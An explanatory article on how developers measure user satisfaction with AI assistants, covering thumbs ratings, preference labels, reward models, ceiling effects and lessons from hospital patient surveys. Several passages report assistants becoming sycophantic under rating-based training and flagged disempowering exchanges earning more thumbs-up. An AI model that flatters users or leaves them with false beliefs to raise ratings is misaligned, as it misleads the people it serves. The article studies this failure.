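# Measuring user experience with AI assistants: satisfaction ratings, ceiling effects and alternative instruments

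## What is being measured, and what the answers are used for

An AI assistant is a program, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that answers people's requests in conversation. Developers ask users what they thought of the answers, mostly through thumb-up and thumb-down buttons, and sometimes through rating scales, surveys or interviews. Most of the replies are favourable. This could be because the service is good, because users are polite, because unhappy users leave without clicking, or because the scale can't separate good answers from excellent ones. Hospitals had the same problem interpreting patient surveys decades ago, and much of what researchers know about it comes from those surveys.

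The subject of these questions is usually called *user experience*. Werning, Escalona and Hinderks, in *Linking User Experience and Business Outcomes*, use the definition from the international standard ISO 9241-210, which is a person's "perceptions and responses" to using a product, system or service, or to the prospect of using it. This broad definition covers pleasure, annoyance, the belief that an answer was right, and even hopes from before the first question. No instrument records all of it, so choosing an instrument also means choosing which part to measure.

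### One conversation, six records

Suppose a user wants to start a lunch-delivery business and asks an assistant for comments on her plan. The plan is weak because she will run out of cash in the fourth month if customers reorder less often than she assumes. The assistant praises the idea, improves the wording, and mentions cash flow in one line near the end, and she is pleased with the response.

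When a user clicks thumbs-up, the developer learns only that the rating was positive. Users usually click nothing. In *UXBench*, Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) counted 65 explicit dislikes in 40,000 sessions with a Chinese assistant. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) found that users of the Asta research tools gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to fewer than 2% of the reports they received.

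A *satisfaction rating* is a user's overall verdict on an answer, a conversation or a product, given as a thumbs up or down, stars or points. On a five-point scale, users rate their satisfaction from 1 (very dissatisfied) to 5 (very satisfied). Companies usually count the 4s and 5s as satisfied and report the percentage. The Net Promoter Score is a related measure, based on how likely users say they are to recommend the product, from 0 to 10. The company subtracts the percentage of people who answer 0 to 6 from the percentage who answer 9 or 10, so a 6 counts the same as a 0.

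Suppose the assistant shows her two answers side by side, and one of them opens with the cash problem. Whichever she picks, the developer stores a *preference label*, a record of which answer a person chose as better. The label doesn't show whether she found the two almost equal or whether both were poor. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists not recording how strongly people prefer an answer as the weakness of this format. Hong and colleagues add that people normally see one answer at a time, so they seldom make side-by-side choices.

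An *experience report* is a user's answer to a question about what happened, such as whether the assistant pointed out a weakness in the user's plan or said when it was unsure. Users can answer such questions whether or not they enjoyed the exchange. Hospitals use questionnaires of this kind, called patient-reported experience measures (PREMs).

An interviewer can ask why a user gave a rating, and may learn that she wanted encouragement before a meeting at the bank and never reached the line about cash flow. Interviews also bring out criticism that high scores don't show. *A move toward patient dissatisfaction?* (Pedersen, Vaag and colleagues, 2026), a critical review of research on patient satisfaction, cites a study in which 45% of 976 patients interviewed after leaving hospital had suggestions for improvement. In another study, about a third of patients wrote suggestions when a form asked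 for them, even though overall scores on the same form were high.

Six months later, the developer could ask whether the business opened, whether the cash ran out, and what she now thinks of the advice. Fewer people answer a later survey, though, and founders whose business has failed may be the least willing. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for conversation with AI characters, and about a year later heard back from 439, or 37.1%. The study applied a statistical correction for uneven dropout, which helps only as far as its assumptions about who drops out are right.

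### Three things under one name

"User experience" covers three separate things: how the exchange felt, what happened in it, and whether it helped the user afterwards. In the lunch-delivery case, the exchange felt good, but the warning took up one line and she still reached the fourth month unprepared. Thumbs ratings, point scales and preference choices mostly measure how the exchange felt. Experience reports describe what happened, and only a follow-up can show whether the exchange helped. An interviewer can ask about all three, but users can report only what they know.

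*Working with AI* (2025), a study of conversations with Microsoft's Copilot, measures user satisfaction and task completion separately. People who do some kinds of task may be harsher critics than others, which would distort a ranking of tasks by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The researchers therefore also had a language model judge from each conversation whether the assistant had completed the task. This is a sensible check, but the lunch-delivery conversation would probably pass it because the user asked for comments and got them.

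It is harder to separate how users feel after a conversation from whether they benefit later, because the later benefit can only be measured after a wait. *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that people felt better after talking with a chatbot than after writing in a journal, especially when the topic was negative. Whether the improvement lasts is still an open question.

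More troubling evidence comes from Claude's feedback buttons. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, sampled over 500,000 interactions that users had rated thumbs up or down. They used a classifier to flag those with "disempowerment potential", meaning that the exchange could leave users with false beliefs or value judgements that are not really their own, or lead them to act against their values. Flagged interactions received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which the user seemed to have already adopted a false belief. The share was well below average where users showed signs of having made such value judgements or taken such actions, but those signs often included expressions of regret.

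The contrast makes sense, since a person who still believes the false claim has no reason to click thumbs-down. The finding doesn't show that users liked these answers *because* of the risky content, since nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful reply, and each rating applied to a whole conversation. But it does show that a thumbs-up can't be taken as evidence that the user benefited.

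### Comparing versions, finding faults, training

Developers put the answers to three uses, and an instrument that suits one can fail another.

To compare versions, a developer runs an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing its figures with those of the old one. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists thumbs, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns among the figures the company checks at this stage. The instrument has to detect small differences between comparable groups, but it doesn't have to explain them. An engineer looking for faults needs to know which answer went wrong and how. Whether the people who complain are typical matters much less to her.

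Thumbs-down ratings are useful to engineers because they usually mean that something went wrong, as OpenAI notes, and one person could read all 65 of the dislikes in Hong and colleagues' sample. But dislikes are too rare to be a good way to compare versions unless the assistant has heavy traffic. If a new version cut the dislike rate by a quarter, from 0.16% of sessions to 0.12%, the developer would need about 137,000 sessions with each version to detect the change reliably (by the standard formula, with 5% significance and 80% power). That is a tiny share of ChatGPT's traffic, but a university that runs its own assistant may need years to collect that many sessions.

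Overall ratings also give little guidance on what to improve. Werning and colleagues asked 146 chatbot users to rate their satisfaction and five qualities of the product, including trust and quality of content. When the analysis considered the five qualities together, only perceived usefulness predicted satisfaction. A developer can learn from this that usefulness matters, but not which answers were useless.

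Even a simple comparison of two versions depends a lot on how the developer summarizes the ratings. Suppose 100 users all rate the old version 4, while 85 rate the new version 5 and 15 rate it 1. The mean rises from 4.0 to 4.4, but the percentage of satisfied users falls from 100 to 85. Pedersen and colleagues warn that the same thing could happen in hospitals, where average satisfaction could improve while more patients fare badly.

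Bias in the instrument matters most when the answers are used for training. In a comparison, the bias often cancels out. If people give extra credit for warmth, for example, the result is still valid when both versions are equally warm. Training, however, keeps whatever change raises the rating. If more warmth raises it, the model becomes warmer, and past some point the result is *sycophancy*, agreement or flattery at the expense of accuracy or good advice. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model that had become sycophantic, probably in part because of thumbs data. The subtitle of *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) describes such feedback as a lens for understanding users that is noisy as a learning signal.

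Hong and colleagues used one set of logs for both purposes. They sorted the failures into ten types, the most common being verbosity, and trained a model to predict whether a user would react well or badly to an answer. The model was right 77.2% of the time on a test set with equal numbers of good and bad reactions, compared with 50% for guessing. That error rate is tolerable for sorting complaints, but a developer who used the same predictions to train an assistant would have to worry about poor answers that score well.

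### How judgements become a reward signal

The standard method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) traces it to Christiano and colleagues, who in 2017 used people's choices between pairs to train programs for Atari games and robots. In 2022 Ouyang and colleagues applied the recipe to large language models and produced InstructGPT. It works like this:

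1. The developer takes a model that has already learned from examples of good answers, gives it a request (the lunch-delivery plan, say) and samples two or more answers. The model chooses its words partly at random, so the answers differ.
2. People say which answer is better. Why not ask for a score? *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives the reason: scores are inconsistent, and a comparison avoids the problem that one person's 6 is another person's 8.
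3. The developer trains a second model, the *preference model*, on these labels. It takes in a request and an answer and puts out a number, $r$, which should be higher for the answers people would choose.
4. The assistant writes new answers, the preference model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The score is now the *reward signal*, the number that training pushes the model to increase. A penalty usually keeps the assistant from moving too far from where it started.

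The usual formula for the third step, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

When two responses have the same score, the preference model predicts that people will choose each one half the time. If the scores differ by 1, it predicts that they will choose the higher-scored response 73% of the time, and if they differ by 2, 88%. Training adjusts the scores so that the model assigns high probability to the choices people made.

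The formula includes only the gap between the two scores. Adding ten to every score changes nothing, so if both comments on the lunch-delivery plan are flattery, the preference model learns which flattery people prefer. The formula also doesn't include how strongly anyone felt. The size of a gap comes from how often people side with *A* in similar cases, so a slight preference shared by everybody produces a larger gap than a passionate one that divides people.

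Thumbs ratings are used differently from comparisons because each one concerns a single answer. A developer can train a model to predict the click and add the prediction to the other reward signals. OpenAI describes combining signals for whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with its written rules for model behaviour with signals for whether users like them. Newer training methods also use synthetic data from such written principles, but human feedback is still central, according to Sharma and colleagues. Developers keep collecting labels and refitting the preference model as the assistant changes.

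### Terms for judging an instrument

A scale has a *ceiling effect* when so many respondents give the top score that it cannot separate good from better. The *top-box share* is the percentage of respondents who choose the highest option. In *Italian Translation, Adaptation, and Validation of the Novel Satisfaction Measure Assessment*, a study of hip and knee replacement, 30% of patients reached the maximum satisfaction score, but only 2% of the same patients reached the maximum on a questionnaire about the joint itself.

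*Social desirability bias* is the tendency to give an answer that seems polite or makes the respondent look good, rather than the accurate one. If the assistant wishes the founder luck and then asks whether it helped, she may say yes even though she has used none of its advice.

*Reliability* is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between the things being compared. Suppose developers collect one rating for each of many versions of an assistant, and a tenth of the variation comes from differences between versions, while the rest comes from mood, task and chance. A single rating then has a reliability of 0.1. If the chance influences are independent across ratings, the average of 36 ratings per version has a reliability of 0.8.

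*Validity* is the degree to which a score reflects what it is meant to measure. Averaging more scores does not improve it, so a million thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings can give a very precise measure of politeness when they were meant to measure something else. *The validation of the visual analogue scale for patient satisfaction* examined a scale for patients with a new hip and found good reliability but a high ceiling effect, which it classes as poor content validity. The scale's consistency is not much help when too many patients mark the top end.

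### Why health services came to distrust the overall score

Many countries require hospitals to measure patient satisfaction, and the surveys have drawn a growing number of objections. One is that researchers have never agreed on what satisfaction is. Pedersen and colleagues find that studies often leave it undefined or define it circularly, as how satisfied the patient is with the service. Studies also report results inconsistently. Of two trials that used the same questionnaire, one gave a mean score of 28.8 out of 32 and the other gave the share of participants who were very or mostly satisfied (71%), so readers cannot tell which treatment patients found more acceptable.

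Patients' scores are also high nearly everywhere, with as many as 70–90% reporting high overall satisfaction. But when Rudman and colleagues analysed separate aspects of care during childbirth, they found that most patients were satisfied with some and dissatisfied with others, which the overall measure had hidden.

Satisfaction also depends on expectations. Two patients can receive the same care and score it differently because they had hoped for different things. The review cites a study of childbirth by Driedger in which a woman's satisfaction depended partly on whether her fears came true. An unreasonable fear that didn't come true raised the score, so satisfaction is not simply care minus expectation.

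The objection most relevant to AI is that a service can raise its scores by pleasing people. Pedersen and colleagues imagine a clinic that has prescribed too many painkillers and whose satisfaction scores fall when it returns to the guidelines. It is unclear how often this happens, and the review also cites work that links higher satisfaction to better use of health resources. Defenders of the surveys accept most of the criticism, but argue that satisfaction is a necessary part of judging care and was never a substitute for the other parts.

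Most of this also applies to AI assistants, whose users bring expectations and enjoy some things that do them no good. Assistants are an easier case in one way, because their users can usually complain at little risk, whereas some patients may fear repercussions if they criticise the staff who treat them. The harder part is that a training run automatically adjusts a model toward whatever raised the last score, which no hospital does with its doctors.

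Pedersen and colleagues would rather have services look for dissatisfaction, because a complaint shows that something went wrong, while praise does not show that everything went right. Their literature search was informal, and they admit that several of their proposals are speculative, but their argument about purpose is stronger. A private clinic that competes for patients needs a scale that can distinguish good from excellent, so a ceiling is a serious defect. A public service mainly needs to know who is about to abandon treatment or lose trust, and a ceiling hardly matters for that. A company choosing between two good versions of an assistant has the same need as the private clinic. When it is looking for users who were dissatisfied with an answer, it can tolerate many ratings at the top of the scale, provided that the dissatisfied users give ratings at all.

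## Testing a rating for a ceiling, and trying to remove it

A company choosing between two good versions of an assistant needs a rating that rises when a good answer gets better. Two quick checks on its existing ratings will show whether scores bunch at the top. To find out whether the bunching hides differences in quality, the company has to run an experiment in which some users get a version it knows is worse.

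### Three checks

The quickest check for a ceiling is the top-box share, the percentage of respondents who give the highest rating. It can be high even when the scale has many points. In *The validation of the visual analogue scale for patient satisfaction*, hip replacement patients marked their satisfaction on a line from 0 to 100, and 42% marked exactly 100.

A rating is usually said to have a ceiling effect when more than 15% of respondents give the highest possible score. *Translation, Cultural Adaptation, and Psychometric Properties of the Danish Version* (Comuth, Lauridsen and colleagues, 2018), a study of a questionnaire about blood-thinning treatment, traces the 15% rule to McHorney and Tarlov, who advised against using a questionnaire if more than 15% of respondents start at its highest or lowest possible score. The rule comes from health questionnaires, which usually add up many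 items, and it makes little sense for a single question. If answers were spread evenly over five options, 20% would land on the top one and the question would fail. A thumbs button always fails, because it has only two options and at least half of the answers must land on one of them.

A scale can also pass the rule and still have a serious ceiling. The Danish patients answered 15 items that add up to a score between 15 and 75, and only 10.3% of them scored 75. Fifty patients on stable treatment filled in the questionnaire twice, two weeks apart. From the differences, the researchers calculated that one person's score has to change by about 5.9 points before anyone can tell the change from noise. But a patient who starts above 69 has no room to improve by that much, and 43.1% of the patients scored above 69.

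This makes the scale nearly useless for tracking one person over time. It matters less for averages, where most of the noise cancels. For the whole group of 232 patients, the smallest detectable change was 0.39 points. The scale can therefore still be used in an A/B test, which compares averages.

Skewness, the next thing to look at, measures how lopsided the scores are:

$$\text{skewness} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{x_i-\bar{x}}{s}\right)^3$$

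Here $\bar{x}$ is the mean and $s$ the standard deviation. A symmetrical distribution has a skewness of 0. When most people score near the top and a few score far below, the cubed distances of those few dominate the sum and the result is negative. Moret, Nguyen and colleagues (2007) report a typical case from a French hospital in *Improvement of psychometric properties of a scale measuring inpatient satisfaction with care*. On questions about staff and daily routine, the mean was 93.6 out of 100, the median 100 and the skewness −2.4. Negative skewness only suggests a ceiling effect, because it would also appear if most users had a decent experience and a few had a terrible one, even if the scale's maximum limited no one's rating.

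The most important check is whether versions known to differ get different scores. Questionnaire researchers call this a known-groups comparison, and the hard part is finding the groups. *Validation of the PREM-MSZ resulting in the PREM-Q8*, a study of an eight-item questionnaire for outpatients, compared "promoters" with "detractors" and found large differences between them, though the questionnaire separated people poorly at the upper end. Those labels normally come from a question about recommending the service. If they did here, the comparison mostly shows that people who answer one question positively also tend to answer eight others positively.

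A developer can test a rating for a ceiling by serving the previous model to a random thousand users for a day and checking whether their scores drop. This does them little harm, since they were using that model a month ago. A hospital can't run this kind of test, because it can't give randomly chosen patients worse care. It helps to test both a large gap in quality and a small gap between two good versions, because a rating can easily detect the large gap and miss the small one. If the scores don't differ, ratings may already be near the top of the scale, or users may be unable to see the difference, which no change to the scale will fix.

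### What disappears above the top option

Suppose every user who is at least pleased gives a 5. A pleased user and an astonished user then give the same rating, and nobody can recover the difference from the data. Statisticians call this *censoring*. A bathroom scale that stops at 120 kilograms similarly gives the same reading for everyone who weighs more than that.

Collecting more ratings doesn't bring the lost differences back, but it can still reveal an improvement, because some users who were just below the top option will move up to it. The question is how many more ratings this takes. Imagine that users' experience follows a bell curve and that a new version shifts the whole curve up by 0.3 standard deviations, a modest but worthwhile gain. With a measure that has no ceiling, the number of users needed for each version, at 80% power and a 5% significance level, is

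$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2}{0.3^2} \approx 174$$

If the developer looks only at the top-box share, the formula becomes

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the top-box shares of the old and new versions. The bell curve gives $p_2$. If 65% of users already choose the top option, the cut-off for a top score lies 0.385 standard deviations below the average experience. After the shift it lies 0.685 below, and 75.3% of users clear it.

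| Top-box share, old version | Top-box share, new version | Users needed per version (about) |
|---|---|---|
| No ceiling, full measurement | – | 174 |
| 50% | 61.8% | 274 |
| 65% | 75.3% | 304 |
| 95% | 97.4% | 980 |

Most of the increase from 174 to 304 users per version comes from using a top-box share, which reduces every rating to a yes or a no, rather than from the ceiling. Even when half of users give the top score, the developer needs 274 per version. Going from 50% to 65% adds only 30 more. The required number rises steeply close to 100%, where few users are left who could move up. By this calculation, the 15% rule is far too strict for an A/B test with decent traffic.

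Comparing average ratings, which use all five options, instead of top-box shares helps only a little in this example. If the other 35% of users divide into 25%, 6%, 3% and 1% on the lower options, the comparison takes about 294 users per version instead of 304.

A ceiling also hides improvement more than damage. At a top-box share of 95%, a version that is worse by 0.3 standard deviations lowers the share to 91.1%, and about 650 users per version are enough to detect the drop. So a saturated rating may still be a reasonable way to detect a bad release, even when it can't rank two good ones.

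These figures include only people who leave a rating. If only 2% do so, as with the Asta research tools, getting 304 ratings per version takes about 15,000 reports per version, and getting 980 takes 49,000. The example also assumes that everyone has the same cut-off for a top score. Real users' cut-offs differ, which adds noise and raises all the figures.

Treating top ratings as censored assumes that users' satisfaction can exceed what the top option records. Caronni, Ramella and colleagues (2023), in *The Rasch Analysis Shows Poor Construct Validity and Low Reliability*, a study of a satisfaction questionnaire for wheelchairs and similar devices, think it unlikely that many patients are satisfied to exactly the same degree, or that nothing could be better. This is persuasive for a wheelchair, which people live with for years, but less so for an assistant, which gets many small requests.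 If someone asks how many grams there are in a cup of flour and gets the right number at once, a 5 may fully describe their satisfaction. The developer can check whether the scale is hiding differences or users have nothing to complain about by looking at ratings for harder requests. If those ratings spread out, the scale had enough room, and the easy requests got top ratings because users had no complaints.

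### Two surveys of assistants

For *Beyond Benchmarks*, Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026) surveyed 388 users in late 2025, recruiting them through professional networks and online communities, mostly on Reddit. Respondents rated each assistant they had used in the past six months from 1 (extremely dissatisfied) to 5 (extremely satisfied). Claude averaged 3.80, ChatGPT 3.78 and DeepSeek 3.78, and the differences were far from statistically significant. The researchers interpret this mainly as a real narrowing of the gap in perceived quality, but concede that a five-point scale may have compressed the differences.

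The comparison is weaker than it looks from the figure of 388, because the ratings come from a second wave of 237 people, of whom only 139 rated ChatGPT, 45 Claude and 40 DeepSeek.

The near-tie probably does not show a ceiling. The share of raters who were extremely satisfied was 27.3% for ChatGPT, 24.4% for Claude and 17.5% for DeepSeek. All three shares exceed the 15% rule's limit, but more than 70% of each platform's raters could have given a higher rating. The scale also showed large differences between other groups. ChatGPT users whose first assistant was ChatGPT gave it 4.16 on average, while those who had come to it from another assistant gave it 2.82.

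The small sample is a better explanation. The published standard deviations give a 95% confidence interval of about −0.33 to +0.37 points for the gap between Claude and ChatGPT, so either product could be ahead by a third of a point. The survey had an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of about half a point. The gap would have had to be larger under the stricter threshold that Awan and colleagues used because they compared many pairs. Under that threshold, even Llama, which averaged 2.95 from 21 raters, did not differ significantly from any of the leaders.

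The study also lost some sensitivity by using statistical tests meant for separate groups of people, even though more than four in five respondents used at least two assistants. The researchers could have compared these respondents' own ratings of different assistants, which would have removed the difference between generous and harsh raters.

The equal averages also hide quite different spreads. Subtracting the study's net satisfaction scores from its top-box shares gives the share of dissatisfied raters: 5% for DeepSeek, 13% for Claude and 19% for ChatGPT. ChatGPT had the largest shares of both delighted and dissatisfied raters, so it ranks first of the three by top-box share but last by net satisfaction. The ranking is weak evidence, since 5% of DeepSeek's raters is two people. The raters also differed in how long they had used each product. More than half of ChatGPT's had used it for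 over 18 months, so people who disliked it may have already left. More than half of DeepSeek's had started within the past six months and may still have been enjoying the novelty.

*The User Experience of AI-Based Chat Software (2025)* (Lewis and Sauro, 2025) reports a survey of 153 Americans, run in January and February 2025 for MeasuringU, a usability research firm. Each person rated one product: 54 rated ChatGPT, 49 Claude and 50 Gemini. The Net Promoter Scores ranged from 39 for ChatGPT to 43 for Claude. With about 50 people per product, a score near 40 has a margin of error of roughly plus or minus 20 points, so a four-point gap is too small to show a difference between the products.

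The survey also included the System Usability Scale (SUS), a ten-item questionnaire scored from 0 to 100. All three products scored in the mid-70s or higher, compared with an average of 68 for more than 500 products, and again no difference between them was significant. On the UX-Lite, a two-item questionnaire about whether the product is easy to use and whether its features meet the user's needs, Gemini scored 84.5, ChatGPT 81.5 and Claude 77.3. The difference between Gemini and Claude just reached significance ($p = 0.05$).

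That result is weak, since it is one borderline difference among many comparisons. It may also reflect differences between the users rather than the products. Claude's users ticked an average of 7.0 items on a ten-item checklist of technical activities, compared with 5.8 for Gemini's users and 4.7 for ChatGPT's. People who do more with computers may ask for harder things and judge the answers more severely. A survey of people who chose their own product can't avoid this problem the way an A/B test does, by assigning users at random.

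So we can't tell from either survey whether the leading products were equally good. A non-significant difference is evidence of equality only if the sample was large enough to detect a difference that matters. Researchers would need roughly 1,900 raters per assistant to show that two assistants' average ratings are within 0.1 points of each other on a five-point scale, even if the products were identical, assuming a spread like the one in the 2026 survey.

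### Changing the scale

The obvious way to fix a scale with a ceiling is to redesign it, and orthopaedic clinics have tried this repeatedly. In *A Comparison of 4 Single-Question Measures of Patient Satisfaction*, Kleiss, Kortlever and colleagues (2020) asked 258 patients "How helpful was this visit?" and randomly assigned each to one of four scales. The top label on the two five-label scales was "One of the most helpful doctor visits I have ever had", which patients should hesitate to choose for every visit.

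| Scale | Patients | Gave the top score | Skewness | Net Promoter Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10, with five labels | 62 | 21% | −0.58 | 35 |
| Five labelled options, no numbers | 70 | 20% | −1.7 | 16 |
| Slider from 0 to 100, numbers visible | 67 | 34% | −3.0 | 67 |
| Slider from 0 to 100, numbers hidden | 59 | 12% | −1.0 | 20 |

Only the slider with hidden numbers had under 15% of its ratings at the top score. It had 7 top scores out of 59, compared with 13 out of 62 on the 0-to-10 scale, so its advantage over the two labelled scales could easily be chance. The slider with visible numbers did clearly worse, perhaps because people aim for 100 when they can see it. The two sliders also appear to have had different wording at their ends, which may explain part of the difference.

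The slider with hidden numbers is best by top-box share, but the 0-to-10 scale is best by skewness. A low top-box share can also mislead. On the scale with five labelled options, only 20% of patients chose the top option, but at least half chose the one just below it, "Exceptionally helpful visit". The cluster of identical answers had moved down one option, and the patients in it were as hard to tell apart as before.

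The last column shows Net Promoter Scores from 16 to 67 depending on the scale, even though the patients came from the same clinics and were assigned to scales at random. This is a reason for caution when comparing scores across companies. Kleiss and colleagues calculated the scores from answers about helpfulness rather than the usual question about recommending, but the lesson about scale design still applies. They also point out that organisations have an incentive not to adopt a better scale, because one with more room at the top gives lower scores and makes it look as if the service got worse.

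A second randomised trial was less encouraging. In *Attempts to limit censoring in measures of patient satisfaction*, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) assigned 212 orthopaedic patients to one of five single-question scales, which varied in their wording, their numbers and whether they used a slider. Between 29% and 68% of patients gave the top score, depending on the scale. A 0-to-10 question about helpfulness did best, but even its share was well above 15%.

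#### Longer scales

Adding steps to a rating scale can reduce a ceiling effect, but the benefit may depend on how many steps the scale had to begin with. At a Swiss hospital, Dell-Kuster, Sanjuan and colleagues (2014), in *Designing questionnaires*, had 2,400 inpatients answer five questions twice, once on a scale from 0 to 10 and once by choosing among three or four labelled answers. The longer scale made little difference for questions with four labelled answers. When asked if they would return to the hospital, 73% chose the top label and 67% still gave a 10. The longer scale helped much more for questions with only three labelled answers. On whether nurses answered questions clearly, the share giving the top answer fell from 80% to 48%.

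The researchers conclude that the longer scale did not substantially reduce the ceiling. That is fair for the four-answer questions and for the results as a whole, since 48% of ratings were still at the top of the scale. But it understates the improvement over the three-answer questions, which is the comparison that matters to a developer whose users can only give a thumbs up or a thumbs down.

The same patient often gave answers that didn't match across the two scales. The rank correlation was about 0.6 for the questions on returning and on quality of treatment, but only about 0.3 for those on information from doctors and nurses. Scale length may not be the only cause, because the questions also differed slightly in wording and order, and the labelled scale put the positive answers first while the numeric scale put them last. Earlier research doesn't settle how much length matters. Dell-Kuster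 and colleagues cite Preston and Colman, who found that reliability and validity improved up to about seven options. They also cite Garratt and colleagues, who got heavily skewed answers from a ten-point scale and fairly symmetrical ones from a five-point scale with a label on every option. Labels seem to matter at least as much as the number of options.

#### Unbalanced scales

An unbalanced scale has more positive options than negative ones, which lets satisfied people report different degrees of satisfaction. The largest improvement in these studies came from such a scale. Moret and colleagues replaced a four-option scale, running from "not at all" to "absolutely", with five options: excellent, very good, good, moderate and poor. The share of patients with a perfect score fell from 25% to 4% on questions about medical information, and from 61% to 8% on questions about staff and daily routine.

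Unfortunately, the way the survey was run changed along with the scale. With the old scale, a research assistant at one hospital handed patients the form the day before they went home. With the new one, patients at 12 hospitals received it by post 15 days after discharge. The response rate fell from 78% to 42%. Patients may be franker at home than in hospital, and different kinds of patients may have replied. The correlation between the two groups of questions also rose from 0.26 to 0.67. Perhaps the old ceiling had hidden a real connection, or perhaps patients who saw "excellent" and "very good" sixteen times in a row began to answer every question from one general impression. The study can't separate these explanations.

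A randomised comparison of four questionnaires by Perneger and colleagues, cited by Dell-Kuster and colleagues, offers some support for unbalanced scales. The questionnaire with an unbalanced five-point scale had the smallest ceiling effect. But *The EUROPEP questionnaire for patient's evaluation of general practice care* used excellent, very good, good, fair and poor with Bulgarian patients, and more than half of them chose "excellent" on all but one item. An unbalanced scale gives satisfied people more positive options, but they can still choose the top one.

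Respondents may also dislike an unbalanced scale. In the study of the PREM-Q8, most participants preferred a plain 1-to-10 scale, even though it tends to produce more top scores. This is a minor problem for a hospital form, but rating an assistant is optional and takes a second. If people find the scale odd, a developer could lose more from missing ratings than it gains in precision.

#### One question after another

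An *iterative* scale, also called a Guttman scale, replaces one broad question with a series of statements, each more extreme than the one before. A respondent goes through them in order until she disagrees, and her score is where she stops. The first statement might be "I noticed at least one small thing that could be better", which nearly everyone should agree with.

Al Salman, Kopp and colleagues (2020), in *What Are the Priming and Ceiling Effects of One Experience Measure*, gave 161 orthopaedic patients both a ladder and an ordinary 0-to-10 scale, in random order. The ladder's introduction invited patients to be critical, and the researchers hoped this would make them franker on the ordinary scale too. It didn't, as patients who did the ladder first gave an average rating of 9.4 on the ordinary scale and the others gave 9.3.

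The ladder reduced the ceiling effect but did not remove it. Its scores, converted to a 0–10 scale, averaged 8.2 with a standard deviation of 2.1, compared with 9.3 and 1.1 on the ordinary scale, where the median was 10. Al Salman and colleagues found no differences between clinicians, or between kinds of patient, on either scale. They suspect that the remaining ceiling hides such differences. The study may also have been too small to find them, since it had 16 clinicians, only three of whom had more than 20 ratings.

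Versluijs and colleagues (2022), in *Factors associated with patient satisfaction measured using an iterative scale*, then tried two ladders on the same 186 patients. Both had a ceiling of 45%, so using a ladder doesn't guarantee a low one. The correlation between the two sets of scores, only 0.27, is more worrying, because two measures of satisfaction with the same visit should agree far better. The ceilings weaken the correlation, since patients who share the top score can't be ranked, but where the ladders did separate patients, they largely did so differently.

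#### Spread is not information

This points to a weakness in most of the research on response formats, where a scale is judged by the shape of its scores and counts as a success when fewer people give the top rating. Adding a random number to every score would also remove a ceiling, but it would make the ratings worse. A slider with hidden numbers may add a little of this noise, because a patient who means "perfect" can easily leave the handle at 97. The trials of single questions don't show whether the new scale is better at separating good visits from slightly less good ones.

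An assistant's developer can fill this gap fairly easily by crossing the two experiments, randomly assigning each user to an old or a new scale and to a better or a worse version of the assistant. The better scale is the one on which the two versions' ratings differ more relative to the noise, regardless of the share of users who choose the top rating.

A top label such as "one of the most helpful answers I have ever had", a fix used in clinics, needs care with assistants because it leads users to compare each answer with past ones. When every assistant gets better, users' standards rise too, and the ratings may stay flat. This does no harm in an A/B test, where both groups have the same history, but it makes the scale a poor measure of progress from year to year.

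### More questions, and harder ones

The other approach is to ask several questions and add up the answers. A five-option question has five possible scores, while the SUS, with ten such questions, has 41. Errors in individual answers partly cancel out, and separate questions can reveal a difference that an overall rating misses. In the survey by Awan and colleagues, Claude and Gemini did not differ significantly in overall satisfaction (3.80 and 3.51), but they did for technical tasks (4.00 and 3.19).

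Adding questions doesn't remove a ceiling by itself. In *Evaluating opportunities for improved orthopedics outpatient satisfaction*, Stephens, Rowberry and colleagues (2020) found that 44% of 5,163 patients had a perfect total on a commercial survey with 25 questions. If patients are easy to please on every question, a satisfied patient gives the top answer to all 25.

Cronbach's alpha, the usual statistic for such questionnaires, doesn't detect a ceiling either. It measures how strongly answers to different items correlate, normally on a scale from 0 to 1, and researchers tend to accept anything above 0.7. The French questions on staff and daily routine had an alpha of 0.81 even though 61% of patients had a perfect score on them.

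A better diagnosis comes from *item response analysis*, which treats a questionnaire like an exam. Exam questions differ in difficulty, and a test made only of easy ones can't find the best student. In the simplest version, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, the chance that a person agrees with an item is

$$P(\text{agrees}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}}$$

where $\theta$ is how satisfied the person is and $b$ is how hard the item is to agree with. This is the same curve as in the Bradley–Terry model of preference labels, with a person and a question in place of two answers. Both quantities are in units called logits. A person whose satisfaction equals the item's difficulty agrees half the time, and a person two logits above it agrees 88% of the time. Her answer is then so predictable that it adds little to what the researcher already knew.

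Caronni and colleagues applied a more elaborate version of this model to the QUEST 2.0, a questionnaire on satisfaction with assistive devices such as wheelchairs, prostheses and communication aids. They collected 250 questionnaires from 79 patients and 32 caregivers in Milan. The device section has eight items, such as weight, comfort and safety, each rated from 1 to 5.

The analysis puts people and items on the same scale. The easiest item to be satisfied with was durability, at −0.39 logits, and the hardest was weight, at 0.36. The average respondent was far above both, at 1.90. In the simple agree-or-disagree version of the model, such a person would agree with the durability item 91% of the time and with the weight item 82% of the time. The eight items are nearly equal in difficulty, and all are too easy for these respondents. An item with a difficulty of 1.90 would divide them evenly,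 and by the standard formula it would yield more than twice as much information about them as an item of average difficulty.

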